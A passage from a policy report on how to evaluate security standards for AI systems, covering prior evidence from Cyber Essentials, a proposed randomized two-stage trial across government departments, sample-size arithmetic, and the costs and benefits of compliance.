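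Studying organisations that didn't choose to join would help. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get the higher certificate and then saw around 80% fewer incidents. Selection is less of a problem here because the company asked its whole network, but a before-and-after figure can't separate the certificate's effect from that of other changes at the time.

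Government contracts offer a better comparison. In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of users said they first joined mainly because a government contract required it. An insurer could compare these firms' claims with those of similar firms whose contracts had no such requirement.

### Evidence about AI standards

There is much less evidence on AI security standards, partly because the standards are new. EN 304 223 has existed for only a year, and NIST has yet to publish a complete overlay. DSIT's survey of businesses and the Irish survey of public bodies recorded what organisations did before the new documents came out. They could serve as baselines, but they can't show whether practices have changed since.

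In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, mainly examines how attackers and defenders use AI. It also identifies two obstacles that evaluators of AI standards would probably face too. There are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, and several of the experts GAO consulted said that organisations share too little data.

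None of this work measures whether an AI security standard reduces incidents. Drafters should look for newer evaluations, but for now they shouldn't promise ministers that a standard will cut incidents by any particular amount. The Cyber Essentials results don't carry over directly to AI systems. Updates and access controls also protect the servers that run them, but the 2015 and 2019 tests didn't cover attacks that hide instructions in a document.

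### A trial that an agency could run

A central agency can get better evidence by introducing its standard in two stages. Suppose a country has 52 departments. The agency draws lots to choose 26 to adopt the standard this year, and the other 26 adopt it a year later. Because the order is random, careful departments are about equally likely to be in either group.

The agency should draw lots by department rather than by system, because staff who learn the new rules for one system will apply them to the other. Independent testers examine all 104 systems before the standard takes effect and again a year later, just before the second group starts. The agency doesn't tell the testers which departments have adopted the standard.

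It could measure the following:

- *Successful attacks in tests.* Testers record whether they can do something clearly harmful within three days, such as open a citizen's file or make an agent change a record. This is the main measure.
- *Detection.* Testers record how long the department takes to notice them.
- *Excess access.* Testers count the records and tools that each system can reach but doesn't need.
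- *Real incidents.* Every department reports these on the same form, and a reviewer notes which controls were in place.
- *Cost.* Departments record the hours and money they spend on each control.

The tests should measure harm rather than compliance with the standard's wording. If the testers only checked whether a department had a register of its agents, the group given the standard would do better simply because the standard required one.

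Some officials will object to leaving half the departments without the standard for a year. The agency can reply that it has too few staff to help everyone at once, and that drawing lots is a fair way to choose who goes first. It should still apply urgent controls everywhere, exclude from the trial any system that could endanger lives, and protect that system immediately.

Suppliers shared between departments are a harder problem. If a supplier fixes its chatbot for a department in the first group, it may send the same update to customers in the second. Both groups then improve, so comparing them understates the standard's effect. The agency should record which systems share a supplier and what each supplier changed.

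### Why rare incidents are a poor measure

It may seem more convincing to count real incidents than successful tests, but serious incidents are usually too rare. If a share *p* of systems has an incident without the standard and a share *q* has one with it, the number of systems needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Suppose that 2% of AI systems have a serious incident each year and that the standard halves this to 1%. The part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0099, or 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01², or 0.0001, gives 295, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,300 systems in each group.

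| Measure | Without the standard | With it | Systems needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incident in a year | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| Breach that loses money or data in a year | 6.5% | 3.25% | 690 |
| Testers succeed, small improvement | 60% | 45% | 170 |
| Testers succeed, large improvement | 60% | 30% | 40 |

The 6.5% comes from figures in the National Audit Office's report. About half of UK businesses had a breach or attack in a year, and about 13% of those lost money or data. The other percentages are illustrative.

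Two systems in the same department share staff and habits, so they provide less information than two unrelated ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, the agency needs 1.3 times as many systems, which raises the 40 in the last row to 52. The trial has 52 in each group, so it could detect a large improvement in the test results but would probably miss a small one.

With the same 52 systems in each group, the agency would expect about one serious incident a year in the group without the standard and one every two years in the group with it. There is a one-in-five chance that neither group would have any in the first year. The trial would have to run for about 45 years to collect enough data on incidents.

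Incident counts also depend on how well people look for incidents and how willing they are to report them. Central government reported up to 114 data breaches to the UK's privacy regulator in the year to June 2024, compared with 65 the year before. Attacks may have increased, or departments may have become better at noticing and reporting them. A standard that requires better logs could therefore raise the number of reported incidents while making systems safer. Penalties can reduce reporting. The electricity expert in the study by Stevens and colleagues said that fining companies for problems they reported themselves discouraged them from sharing information.

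There may also be no national figure for comparison. *Cyber security and resilience* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the NCSC had not published a unified statistical analysis of cyber threats to the public sector.

Individual incidents are still worth studying closely, even when they don't expose a gap in the standard. If a department ignored the relevant control, the agency needs to find out why, since a new control won't help a department that didn't follow the existing one.

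### Whether the improvement is worth the cost

A standard pays for itself if the losses it prevents exceed what organisations spend on following it. Suppose compliance costs £20,000 a year for each system and cuts that system's yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. If an incident costs £1 million, the standard saves an average of £10,000 a year, which is less than the cost of compliance, but if an incident costs £3 million, it saves £30,000, which is more.

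The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss, which is hard to know. Criminals attacked the British Library in October 2023. The library put its direct extra costs at £600,000 by the following March, but told the auditors that the final total would be many times higher. Some harm also has no obvious price. An attack on a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals led two hospital trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

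Compliance costs are easier to measure, but organisations often overlook the time they spend preparing for inspections. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one inspection under the tax standard, and electricity companies often spend a year preparing for theirs. An evaluator should record this time separately from time spent on security, because the agency may be able to reduce it without making any system less safe.

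Even the evaluation of Cyber Essentials doesn't include a full comparison of costs and benefits. Pye Tait reports that 58% of users thought certification was good value and that the scheme costs the government little, but doesn't estimate the losses the scheme prevents.

An agency can judge controls better if it measures the time spent on each one separately during the trial. If departments spend 200 hours a year on a control and testers still break in as easily as before, the agency should consider dropping the control at the next revision.
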